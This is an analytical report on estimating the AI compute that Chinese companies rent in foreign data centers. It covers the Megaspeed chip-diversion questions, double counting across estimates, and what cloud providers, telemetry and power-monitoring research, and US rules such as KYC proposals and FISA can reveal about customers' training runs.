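The list leaves out Alibaba's projects, ByteDance's reported rentals in Virginia and the rest of Nscale's contracts, none of which has a published chip count. But it includes a lot of capacity that may not be running. If the Oracle cluster had only 120,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be about 270,000, and a third of that would be Aolani's chips, which have not yet arrived.

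An estimate of what Chinese companies could train today should leave out planned capacity, because the chips aren't installed yet, but a forecast for 2027 should include some of it, reduced by the chance that the projects fail. That chance rose in November 2026. Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The amount of compute that Chinese companies rent may therefore have stopped growing, or even fallen, since the estimates came out.

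### Deals that nobody has discovered

ChinaTalk uses a multiplier to try to correct for rentals that reporters and analysts have probably missed, which would make a sum of the known ones too low. It considers Chinese use of neoclouds the least understood part of the subject, and reports hearing many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for compute. The number of those requests that led to contracts is unknown.

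The multiplier has to be guessed, because there is no way to tell from the number of known deals how many are missing. ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's lower bound. If both estimates had been based on the same reported deals, a multiplier of 1.5 would explain the whole difference between them, and no specific evidence would support the extra 356,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate also depends on which deals the multiplier applies to. Increasing the table's total of 770,000 by half would add about 385,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from scaling up the Oracle cluster. But a cluster of 250,000 chips needs several large buildings, a huge power supply and billions of dollars of financing. A second one would be hard to miss, so undiscovered rentals are more likely to be small. Applying the multiplier only to the smaller deals, and assuming that reporters have found only a third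 of them, would add about 300,000.

The Nscale report gives a rough idea of how much compute newly discovered deals can add. Tencent's reported contracts with Datasection were worth over $1.2 billion for part of 15,000 Blackwell chips, or at least $80,000 per chip. At that price, Nscale's $3 billion would pay for at most 37,500 chips, or 94,000 H100-equivalents, about 9 percent of ChinaTalk's median. The contracts may cover different numbers of years, so the comparison is only approximate. About three more discoveries of this size would raise the 770,000 in the table to ChinaTalk's median.

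That makes the median plausible if the Oracle cluster is as large as SemiAnalysis forecast. If the cluster is closer to 120,000, reaching the median would take about 760,000 H100-equivalents in undiscovered or uncounted deals, nearly three times the table's total. Reaching the top of ChinaTalk's range, 1.8 million, would take another million H100-equivalents in such deals even if the Oracle cluster is as large as forecast. The present evidence supports the lower half of the range better than the upper half.

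### Do two matching totals confirm the estimate?

The day after publishing its count of chips, ChinaTalk published a second figure by a different researcher, who estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs. The two researchers did not compare results until they had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

The second estimate starts with inference. It adds up the compute needed for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and the total is equivalent to 237,000 H100s running continuously. Many of these inputs are guesses. The largest, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, is for AI that Chinese businesses build into their own software. The researcher estimated American demand for such AI, using OpenAI's published customer figures as a starting point, and assumed that China's is 40 percent as large.

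Because chips that serve users are often waiting for requests, the researcher assumes they work at 55 percent of their capacity:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 = about 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference

Training comes next. DeepSeek disclosed that the training run for its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. The researcher increased this by half for likely underreporting and used it as a guide to what other Chinese developers need. Together they come to about 298 million H100-hours a year. A training chip that runs for four months of the year at 80 percent of capacity provides 2,336 hours:

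298 million ÷ 2,336 = about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training

Inference and training together need about 558,000 H100-equivalents. In the last step, the researcher assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has are in use at any moment, and divides by that:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = about 2.8 million

This last assumption multiplies the preceding figure by five. At 10 percent, the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. ChinaTalk bases the 20 percent figure on conversations and the range others have proposed, and says it deserves more research.

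The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. One reason given for the 20 percent is that training chips sit idle between runs, but the figure of 128,000 already allows for eight idle months a year. The 431,000 inference chips also include an allowance for quiet hours. Training would keep about 34,000 H100s busy on average over the year. Adding the 237,000 for inference and dividing by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million, half the published result. That may be too low, because some of the chips in the 55 percent adjustment are busy but slow, for example while they wait for data from memory. The correct answer on ChinaTalk's own inputs is probably between 1.4 and 2.8 million, which weakens the match between the two totals.

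Using the match to support the figure for remote access has another problem. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of all the chips China has ever purchased that are working at a given moment. It is low partly because many of those chips are still in transit or in new clusters that are not fully running. But Oracle purchased the chips that it rents to Chinese companies, and those customers pay by the month or year, so they have good reason to keep the chips busy. If the 2.8 million refers to purchased chips, it should be compared with the 1.8 million that the first estimate counts inside China, and those two figures do not agree.

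Suppose instead that the second total does include rented chips. Subtracting the 1.8 million in China would then give a separate estimate of what Chinese companies use abroad:

| Share of chips in use | Total compute implied | Left for remote access |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 3.8 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.0 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | Close to zero |

At about 31 percent, the chips inside China would be enough for all the work in the second estimate, so Chinese companies would not need to rent any. The reported leases show that they do rent, perhaps because they want newer chips than they can buy. The demand estimate is therefore consistent with Chinese companies renting a million H100-equivalents or very few.

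## How can a foreign cluster be tied to a rival's AI program?

Attributing a foreign cluster to a company and a country's AI program requires establishing who owns the chips, who pays for them, who runs work on them, and whether that user serves a state program. Public records often identify the owner and sometimes the payer. Identifying the user usually requires a source with inside knowledge. There is little evidence about links to state programs, even for the clusters that reporters have studied most closely.

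| Cluster | Who owns the chips? | Who pays? | Who runs the work? | Does the user serve a state program? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indosat, Jakarta | Indosat | INF Tech | INF Tech, possibly with Fudan University researchers | INF denies doing military research |
| Aolani, Malaysia | Aolani | ByteDance | ByteDance, according to unnamed sources | Not established |
| Datasection, Japan | Datasection | NauNau Japan, an intermediary | Tencent, according to unnamed sources | Not established |
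| Megaspeed, Malaysia and Indonesia | Megaspeed, whose own ownership is in dispute | Alibaba and other clients | Mostly unknown | Not established |

A claim about what the Chinese government or army can do with a cluster needs evidence connecting the user's work to the state, which a lease does not provide.

### What the records can establish

A company register lists a cloud provider's directors and shareholders, but it may not show who controls those shareholders. In Singapore, anyone can look up a company's shareholders, but only law enforcement agencies can see who ultimately controls it, according to Know Your Customer, a firm that sells company records. A 2024 amendment requires companies in Malaysia to keep a register of their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, according to SSM, the country's company registrar. Tan notes that shell companies can obscure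 these people, so a register entry that names a Singaporean shareholder is only a starting point for identifying them.

Stock-exchange filings contain more financial detail. Analysts know from them that one customer provides more than two-thirds of DayOne's revenue, although the prospectus does not name the customer. Filings by lenders can be even more specific, because a borrower has to describe the equipment it offers as security. A serial number in such a filing can place a particular server in a particular city, which very few other public records can do, but it does not show who uses the server.

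A Malaysian customs record from June 2024, published in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), shows that the California company Aivres sent $25.4 million of servers with Nvidia H800 chips by air from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The record names the buyer, but it cannot show where the servers went after they cleared customs. Singapore's government had the same problem in a 2025 fraud case. Its minister K. Shanmugam said that servers had gone to Malaysia, but that he did not know whether Malaysia "was a final destination," according to Fortune (2025).

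Tenders come closest to showing a connection with the state, because Chinese public institutions publish documents that name the buyer, the hardware and often the purpose. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats through public records, lists a contract for a medical AI platform at Peking University's Health Science Centre. It included Nvidia networking equipment subject to US export controls. But tenders mostly cover public institutions, and a private company such as ByteDance can rent a cluster without one.

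Planning and power permits usually name the developer of a site, who may apply before the chip owner or the tenant has signed anything.

Suppliers know their own buyers, but Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia can also inspect a customer's site. Its findings are useful but not independent, because Nvidia has a commercial interest in continuing the sales.

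Employees, bankers and people involved in a deal can sometimes name the cluster's user. Reporters learned about INF Tech in Jakarta and ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani this way. But outsiders cannot question an unnamed source, who may know only part of the arrangement. The cloud provider's records could often confirm who the user is, but outsiders rarely see them.

### Who owns Megaspeed?

Investigators have used nearly all these kinds of evidence on Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud provider, and still disagree about what it is. It began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. The New York Times found that 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments.

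According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, 7Road sold the subsidiary in 2023 to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, a businesswoman also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, that company sold Megaspeed to a shell company belonging to Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days later. Bloomberg (2026) instead reports that the approval came within four days of Megaspeed's creation, and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

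The change of ownership mattered because that same month the United States began requiring licenses for sales to Chinese companies' foreign sites. If Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary, its later purchases would have been illegal without a license. Nvidia says its compliance team found that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. In a letter to the Commerce Department (Senator Cotton's office, 2025), US Senator Tom Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of a company owned by the Chinese government. Both statements can be true, since Nvidia's describes Megaspeed's shareholders after the sale and Cotton's describes its origins.

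The main dispute is whether Tan Yong Pong controls Megaspeed. The New York Times traced his shell company to the address of an accounting firm, whose employees did not know how to reach him. The Straits Times visited his registered home in Singapore, where a relative said he was believed to be living in China. A human resources manager told The New York Times that most of Megaspeed's directors were based in China and seldom visited. C4ADS (2026) concluded that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. This evidence is good reason to doubt that the ownership register is complete, but it does not identify another owner.

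Some other evidence is weaker. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) raises the possibility that Megaspeed is a front for the Chinese government. Nearly empty offices would fit that explanation, but a company that keeps its servers in other firms' data centers may not need many office staff.

### Who paid for the chips, and who used them?

At the end of 2023 Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and it has not explained where the money came from. Some of it may have come from Alibaba. Singapore business filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

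Alibaba was also one of Megaspeed's main customers, so the financing could have been an advance payment for computing capacity. It could also mean Megaspeed was buying chips on Alibaba's behalf, which US authorities might consider unlawful. Culper Research goes further and alleges that Alibaba secretly financed Megaspeed, according to Benzinga. Culper is a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, so its allegation needs support from other evidence.

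There is better evidence that Chinese companies used at least some of the chips. The reports about Alibaba suggest this, and the human resources manager said most of Megaspeed's clients were Chinese. Such use would have been legal at the time if the chips stayed abroad and Megaspeed was not acting for a Chinese buyer.

### Did Megaspeed send chips to China?

In September 2024 an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited a data center in Johor and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. US officials suspected that some of it might later go to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. The equipment could also have been waiting to be installed.

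The larger discrepancy is between the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. More than half the imported chips were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when visiting the data centers, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing from the data centers.

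These figures are hard to reconcile. If more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models. The count of 86,000 must then have included at least 18,000 Blackwells, far more than a few thousand. The inspections may have taken place at different times, or the customs data may be missing some older chips. Either way, the difference of 50,000 is a rough measure of how many chips Nvidia did not count, not of how many went to China. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

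Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says it complies with US export controls. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed as a tenant in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed may have moved its servers when it left, so a 2025 inventory no longer reliably shows where they are.

The company became the subject of a much larger scandal after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an extramarital affair on November 8, 2026. The New York Times identified the other person as Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and reported that US intelligence officials believed China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. ChinaTechNews.com's *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) says that the allegation remains unproven and that Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) reports that Beijing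 denies she was a spy.

Megaspeed said Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business. It called the claims "not supported by verifiable evidence," according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). The espionage allegation is weak evidence of where the chips are, because all 50,000 could still be in Southeast Asia even if it is true.

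### The Blackwell chips in Shanghai

Bloomberg reported on November 27 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 rack as security for a $14 million bank loan. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had once said such systems were too big to smuggle, as a rack holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms.

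The loan documents gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg's reporters entered it in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack, according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). Gigabyte would not name the rack's first buyer. It later said it had shipped the racks to Malaysia under an export license (EconoTimes, *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*, 2026). The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a Blackwell server at the site and listed 32 servers with H200 chips.

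The filings are strong evidence that Blackwell chips reached Shanghai, but much weaker evidence about Megaspeed's missing chips. According to Epoch AI, press reports name Aivres and Nvidia as Megaspeed's suppliers, so a rack built by Gigabyte may never have belonged to Megaspeed. Shuoyao describes its ties with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation.

The amount of hardware is also small. The rack is equivalent to about 180 H100s. If each of the 32 H200 servers has eight chips, they add 256. Even with the other Blackwell server, the filings probably describe fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents. By comparison, Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 50,000 missing chips are B200s, which makes all 50,000 equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

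### How the same chips get counted twice

The missing chips could all be outside China, all in China, or divided between the two:

| What happened to the 50,000 chips | Megaspeed chips outside China | Megaspeed chips in China |
|---|---|---|
| All stayed abroad | 136,000 | 0 |
| Half went to China | 111,000 | 25,000 |
| All went to China | 86,000 | 50,000 |

Every row adds up to 136,000. But suppose one researcher uses customs records to estimate rented capacity and credits all 136,000 chips to Megaspeed's Chinese customers. Another researcher uses the reports of missing chips to estimate smuggling and counts 50,000. Anyone who adds the two estimates gets:

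136,000 + 50,000 = 186,000 chips

That is 50,000 more than Megaspeed is known to have imported. Counting those chips twice would add about 111,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 percent, to a total for China like ChinaTalk's 2.8 million.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate avoids double counting on its own because it leaves out cloud capacity abroad. But adding its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to a separate estimate of rentals, such as ChinaTalk's million used abroad, could count some of Megaspeed's servers twice.

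A wrong guess about Megaspeed can also distort a smuggling estimate by more than the number of chips involved. The 111,000 H100-equivalents are almost 40 percent of the total in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, and Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips went to China. Because it thinks that only about a quarter of diversion comes to light, it multiplies the known cases by about four in that part of the model, which also multiplies any error about Megaspeed.

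Mistaking two cases for one would cause an undercount. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting Supermicro servers to China through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. According to Quartz (2026), Bloomberg identified the company as Bangkok-based OBON and reported that Alibaba was among the final customers. Alibaba denies any business relationship with OBON, and US authorities have not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Epoch AI treats the Supermicro case as separate from the Megaspeed case. A researcher who merged them because both involve Southeast Asia and reports about Alibaba could leave out more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

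A server can also change categories if it runs a Chinese customer's work in Malaysia one year and is in Shanghai the next. Analysts can avoid counting it twice by assigning each chip to its location on a single date. The available records for Megaspeed are too incomplete to do this with much confidence, so a range reflects the evidence better than a single figure.

### Missed tenants and misclassified servers

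A use count understates China's compute when it misses a Chinese tenant. For example, if Aolani completes its cluster for ByteDance, a researcher who knows only that a Singaporean company bought the servers would leave 90,000 H100-equivalents out of China's total. A researcher who traced Datasection's revenue only as far as NauNau Japan would assign the chips that earned it to Japan.

The opposite mistake is to count every foreign server that a Chinese company uses as part of China's AI program. This could produce a very large error for ByteDance. If all of the roughly 460 megawatts that it appears to lease from DayOne went to B200 servers:

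460 MW ÷ 2.08 kW per chip = about 221,000 chips

221,000 × 2.5 = about 553,000 H100-equivalents

But many of ByteDance's foreign servers store and deliver TikTok videos or choose what users see. If, for illustration, only a fifth of the power went to B200s that train or run language models, the figure would fall to about 111,000. An estimate can therefore be several times too high even if analysts identify the tenant correctly.

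Chip type can help separate these uses. Tan suggests that US restrictions could apply only to processors more powerful than those needed for video streaming, storage and similar services. An estimator could use a similar test to exclude ordinary servers, but it would not exclude advanced AI chips that run recommendation systems. Whether those chips belong in the total depends on the purpose of the estimate.

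### Does a private company's compute belong to the state?

Some analysts see Chinese companies' compute as a national resource. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a "state-directed campaign" to dominate AI through new infrastructure, overseas projects and military-civil fusion (China's policy of sharing technology between civilian organizations and the armed forces). On this view, a cluster that ByteDance rents in Malaysia adds to the state's capabilities regardless of who signed the lease. State ownership and financing of technology companies lend this view some support. State bodies own part of 7Road, and a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency lent Kezhan $13 million.

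The opposing view is that most of these companies are commercial businesses with their own customers and priorities. INF Tech, for example, reportedly rented its chips in Jakarta for AI in finance and science. A state-owned lender may only expect a company to repay its loan. Offshore renting also partly works against Beijing's push for domestic chips, which suggests the companies have considerable freedom, although Beijing could be tolerating foreign rentals while its own chip industry catches up.

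Tan writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries. This count does not show how many of them obtained access or how many chips they used.

The evidence about purchases inside China is firmer. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Reuters found procurement records showing that a US-blacklisted university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026.

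These purchases show that state-linked institutions want advanced chips and can get them, but 56 chips are very few compared with the million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may use abroad. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they cover only six months of government records and only chips the documents mention explicitly. The most sensitive military and intelligence projects are also unlikely to publish tenders. The evidence cannot rule out large-scale state use of rented chips, but it does not justify assuming that most of those chips serve the state.

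State agencies could also benefit from a foreign cluster without renting it. If ByteDance trains a model in Malaysia and copies it to China, a government agency could use the model there. This is a good reason to include private companies' training compute when estimating how capable China's models could become, but it doesn't justify counting the cluster as compute the government controls, because ByteDance still decides what runs on it and a foreign company still owns the chips.

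## Does renting hide a rival's AI work or expose it?

Renting hides a Chinese company's AI work from outside researchers but exposes much of it to the cloud provider. The provider knows from its invoices how many chips a customer has and for how long, and can work out how large a training run those chips could support. The US government could get this information far more easily from American providers than from foreign ones, but there is no public evidence that it has ever compiled a total.

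### The case that renting hides the work

Satellite images and chip purchases reveal little about who rents a provider's chips. No large American provider publishes the share of its compute that Chinese customers use, and no authority appears to have collected that figure.

According to Tan, customers can make themselves harder to find by spreading training work across several clusters to disguise its total size, hiding their owners behind shell companies, or using virtual private networks to mask where they connect from. Splitting one large run between distant sites is inefficient, but a developer can easily divide its experiments and inference among several providers. An intermediary such as NauNau Japan can also keep a Chinese customer's name off the provider's contracts.

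Providers have commercial reasons not to check what their customers are doing. They generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy. Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that some providers sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents the provider from seeing inside the customer's system. Heim and Egan add that companies sometimes follow only the letter of the law, because directors have a duty to maximize profits. A neocloud that depends on one Chinese customer has little to gain from asking what that customer is training.

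### The case that renting exposes it

A company that sells a chip to a buyer in China has little control over who uses it next, and none over what they use it for. A company that rents out the same chip keeps possession of it, so it can check the customer's identity repeatedly, measure how much compute the customer uses, and cut off access at any time. Heim and Egan made this comparison in a submission to BIS in December 2023. They argued against a general ban on rentals to Chinese customers, partly because the United States could lose access to intelligence.

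Tan notes that US law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer that rents from one of these providers may be giving US agencies a view of its progress. The agencies have no comparable view of work done on chips inside China. Tan suggests that Washington may have had a strategic reason to leave cloud access unregulated, because it offered "a window into the activities of Chinese tech companies."

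This argument has two weaknesses. First, Chinese companies can avoid the risk by renting from foreign providers, so the ones with the most to hide may be the hardest to watch. Second, the chips that let an agency observe a training run also help the Chinese developer finish it. An agency might learn the run's size and timing while the developer copied the finished model home. Tan considers it an open question whether the intelligence is worth helping the developer.

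### What a provider can work out

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six of them. It distinguishes several kinds of records:

| Record | What it can show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who signed up and where users connect from | Often |
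| Chip type, number of chips and hours | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the work resembles training or inference | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| Activity of the processors and memory inside each server | The same, in more detail | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| Code, data and training settings | What the customer is building | Providers do not normally collect this |

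Billing records are the most reliable evidence of how much computing a customer used, because the provider needs them to get paid. AI chips usually serve one customer at a time, so the provider can multiply the customer's chip-hours by the chips' peak speed to find the most computation the customer could have done. Heim and Egan calculated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days. They assumed that the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

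The same assumptions show how much Aolani could learn from its own contract if it completed the planned cluster for ByteDance, equivalent to 90,000 H100s:

90,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 = about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁹) = about 2.8 million seconds, or a little over a month

INF Tech's Jakarta cluster, at 5,800 H100-equivalents, would need about 500 days for a training run of that size, so Indosat could rule out INF finishing one within a year without looking at its work. But Indosat could not tell from the bill whether INF was training a smaller model, serving users or leaving the chips idle.

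The way a customer orders chips gives the provider another clue to their purpose, because a large training run, unlike inference, needs one big, tightly connected cluster. When Heim and Egan wrote, customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed the cluster for them. The provider's engineers could then have a good idea of what the cluster was for before it was switched on.

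Network traffic can show how the customer uses the cluster. A model that serves the public steadily sends answers to many internet addresses, though traffic often falls at night. During training, the chips exchange large amounts of data with each other at regular intervals, and little data enters or leaves the cluster.

Software can recognize these differences. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. They used nine basic readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, which the chips report without slowing down. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They also tested 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The classifier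 caught at least 99.6 percent of the workloads that used several chips, but no test used more than eight chips.

Even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, 50 of them training. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would correctly flag about 49 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. A provider could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only the few customers with thousands of chips.

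A government that does not trust the provider would need its own measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single H200 GPU with a probe and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating pattern of training in a whole facility's power use. In simulations, their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way over a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

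These results suggest that a meter could one day be used to check what the operator of a foreign data center declares about the work done there. But neither method has been tested at a large commercial site with several tenants, where one company's training might be harder to pick out. Installing the meter would also normally require permission from the operator or the host government.

### What the provider cannot see

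A provider that does not read its customer's code or data cannot tell which model the customer is training or what it is for. Oracle could probably tell that ByteDance was running a large training job in Johor, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the result was the next version of Doubao or a video recommendation system. Oracle also could not tell from its records whether a Chinese government agency planned to use the model later.

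Each provider sees only its own part of a customer's work. If ByteDance rents from Oracle and Aolani, neither company's invoices show the total. Heim and Egan suggested that providers compare their lists of large customers using cryptography that reveals only the names that appear on more than one list. This would miss a customer that uses a different shell company for each contract.

Subletting can also obscure which developer used the computing power. If Alibaba rented a cluster abroad and leased it to Moonshot, the foreign provider could measure the computation accurately but attribute it to Alibaba. China's total would be unaffected.

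Most providers could learn more by inspecting the work itself, but customers with valuable models would object and might leave. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that protected areas of a chip or server could instead let a customer prove certain facts about its work without revealing the rest. These tools need further development before providers could use them this way.

### Which providers US intelligence law reaches

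The law behind Tan's argument is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Its usefulness depends on the type of provider:

| Provider | Does the authority Tan describes apply? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler, such as Oracle | Yes, for foreign customers outside the United States | Many customers, and resellers between the provider and the user |
| US neocloud, such as CoreWeave | Yes, on the same basis | Another cloud company may be the direct customer |
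| Foreign neocloud, such as Aolani | Not as a US provider | Washington needs another source of information |

An American neocloud is a US provider, like Oracle, so the two differ mainly in practical ways. A neocloud with a few large customers may know each of them well. But if one of those customers is another cloud company, such as Microsoft, an investigator would have to ask Microsoft who used the chips.

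The location of the servers may matter less than the location of the customer. ByteDance's engineers in Beijing are foreigners outside the United States whether they use Oracle's chips in Virginia or in Johor, and Oracle's headquarters presumably has the billing records for both. But employees of a Chinese company's American subsidiary who work in Virginia are inside the United States, so the U.S. government would need a different legal basis to collect information about them.

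Aolani has its headquarters in Singapore and its known servers in Malaysia, so the US government cannot count on FISA to obtain its records. US agencies could try to spy on the company or ask Singapore and Malaysia for help. BIS could also demand information as a condition of an export license. Even so, a Chinese developer that wanted to hide its work would be safer renting from Aolani than from Oracle, as long as Aolani kept its records private.

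An agency that has legal authority may not have used it. Intelligence agencies also tend to start with a particular person or company, so they may be better at finding out what Moonshot is training than at adding up the computing used by hundreds of Chinese customers, many of which nobody has reason to suspect.

### Attempts to collect the information

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks already follow, require a business to establish who its customers are and who controls them. Heim and Egan proposed applying these rules to any cloud customer whose computation passed 10²⁶ operations, with warnings at 50 and 80 percent of that amount. Providers would also have to identify the people who ultimately own the customer.

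Heim and Egan wanted the Commerce Department to monitor smaller customers too, by collecting figures every six months on how much compute US providers had contracted to each region. Those figures would have come close to the missing total for China, but they would have covered only US providers, and ByteDance's compute might have been counted under Singapore if it rented through a subsidiary there. Heim and Egan recognized that strict American rules could send customers to less regulated countries, so they recommended a shared scheme with major hosts such as Singapore and Japan.

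In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* proposed a narrower version. US cloud providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and the rules would extend to foreign companies that resell US cloud services, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* adds that providers would have to report transactions that could lead to a foreigner training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Providers could not avoid this duty by deliberately ignoring signs of such a transaction.

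The proposal would have covered ByteDance's rental from Oracle but not its rental from Aolani, because Aolani owns its chips and does not resell an American service. It would have revealed large training runs, but not inference or total use.

The Trump administration rescinded one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, still listed the rule as proposed in a copy from March 2025. In May 2026, Tan described cloud access as largely unregulated.

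Know-your-customer (KYC) requirements remained in individual deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration had applied many of them case by case or through agreements with other governments. The US government therefore received some information about users, but in separate files on particular shipments.

The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, for example, requires the exporter to give the Bureau of Industry and Security a list of intended remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will keep out military users and blacklisted companies. If the buyer rents out its chips, it may not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without the bureau's permission.

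These conditions apply only to chips that the United States licenses for export to China or Macau under the new policy. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s for a data center in China therefore has to disclose its customers to the US government, but the rule did not require this of a neocloud with the same chips in Malaysia. The lists name intended users before the chips arrive, so BIS would have to check later who actually used the chips, and many of the records would be in China.

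In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that BIS's enforcement arm had started reviewing how Chinese companies get access to Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc explains that the review would produce one list of countries with black markets that send restricted chips to China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The review began a few days after Kratsios accused Moonshot of using restricted chips in Thailand.

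A list of countries would show investigators where to look, but not how many chips Chinese customers rent. The review also went beyond the usual work of an enforcement team, because remote access was still legal. BIS had built its powers around the movement of physical goods, and it was unclear whether it could regulate cloud contracts. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give it that power, but the Senate had not.

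Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Five people told the Financial Times that Nvidia had communicated the requirement verbally and that it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

To follow the requirement, a provider would have to sort its customers by nationality, which is what researchers need for a use count. Nvidia could then learn each partner's Chinese share, but that share alone doesn't show how many chips Chinese companies rent. A provider that rented 36,000 chips to ByteDance could comply by renting about 37,500 similar chips to other customers, and a larger provider could rent far more to Chinese companies. Because existing contracts are exempt, the requirement would also reveal little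 about the capacity in current estimates.

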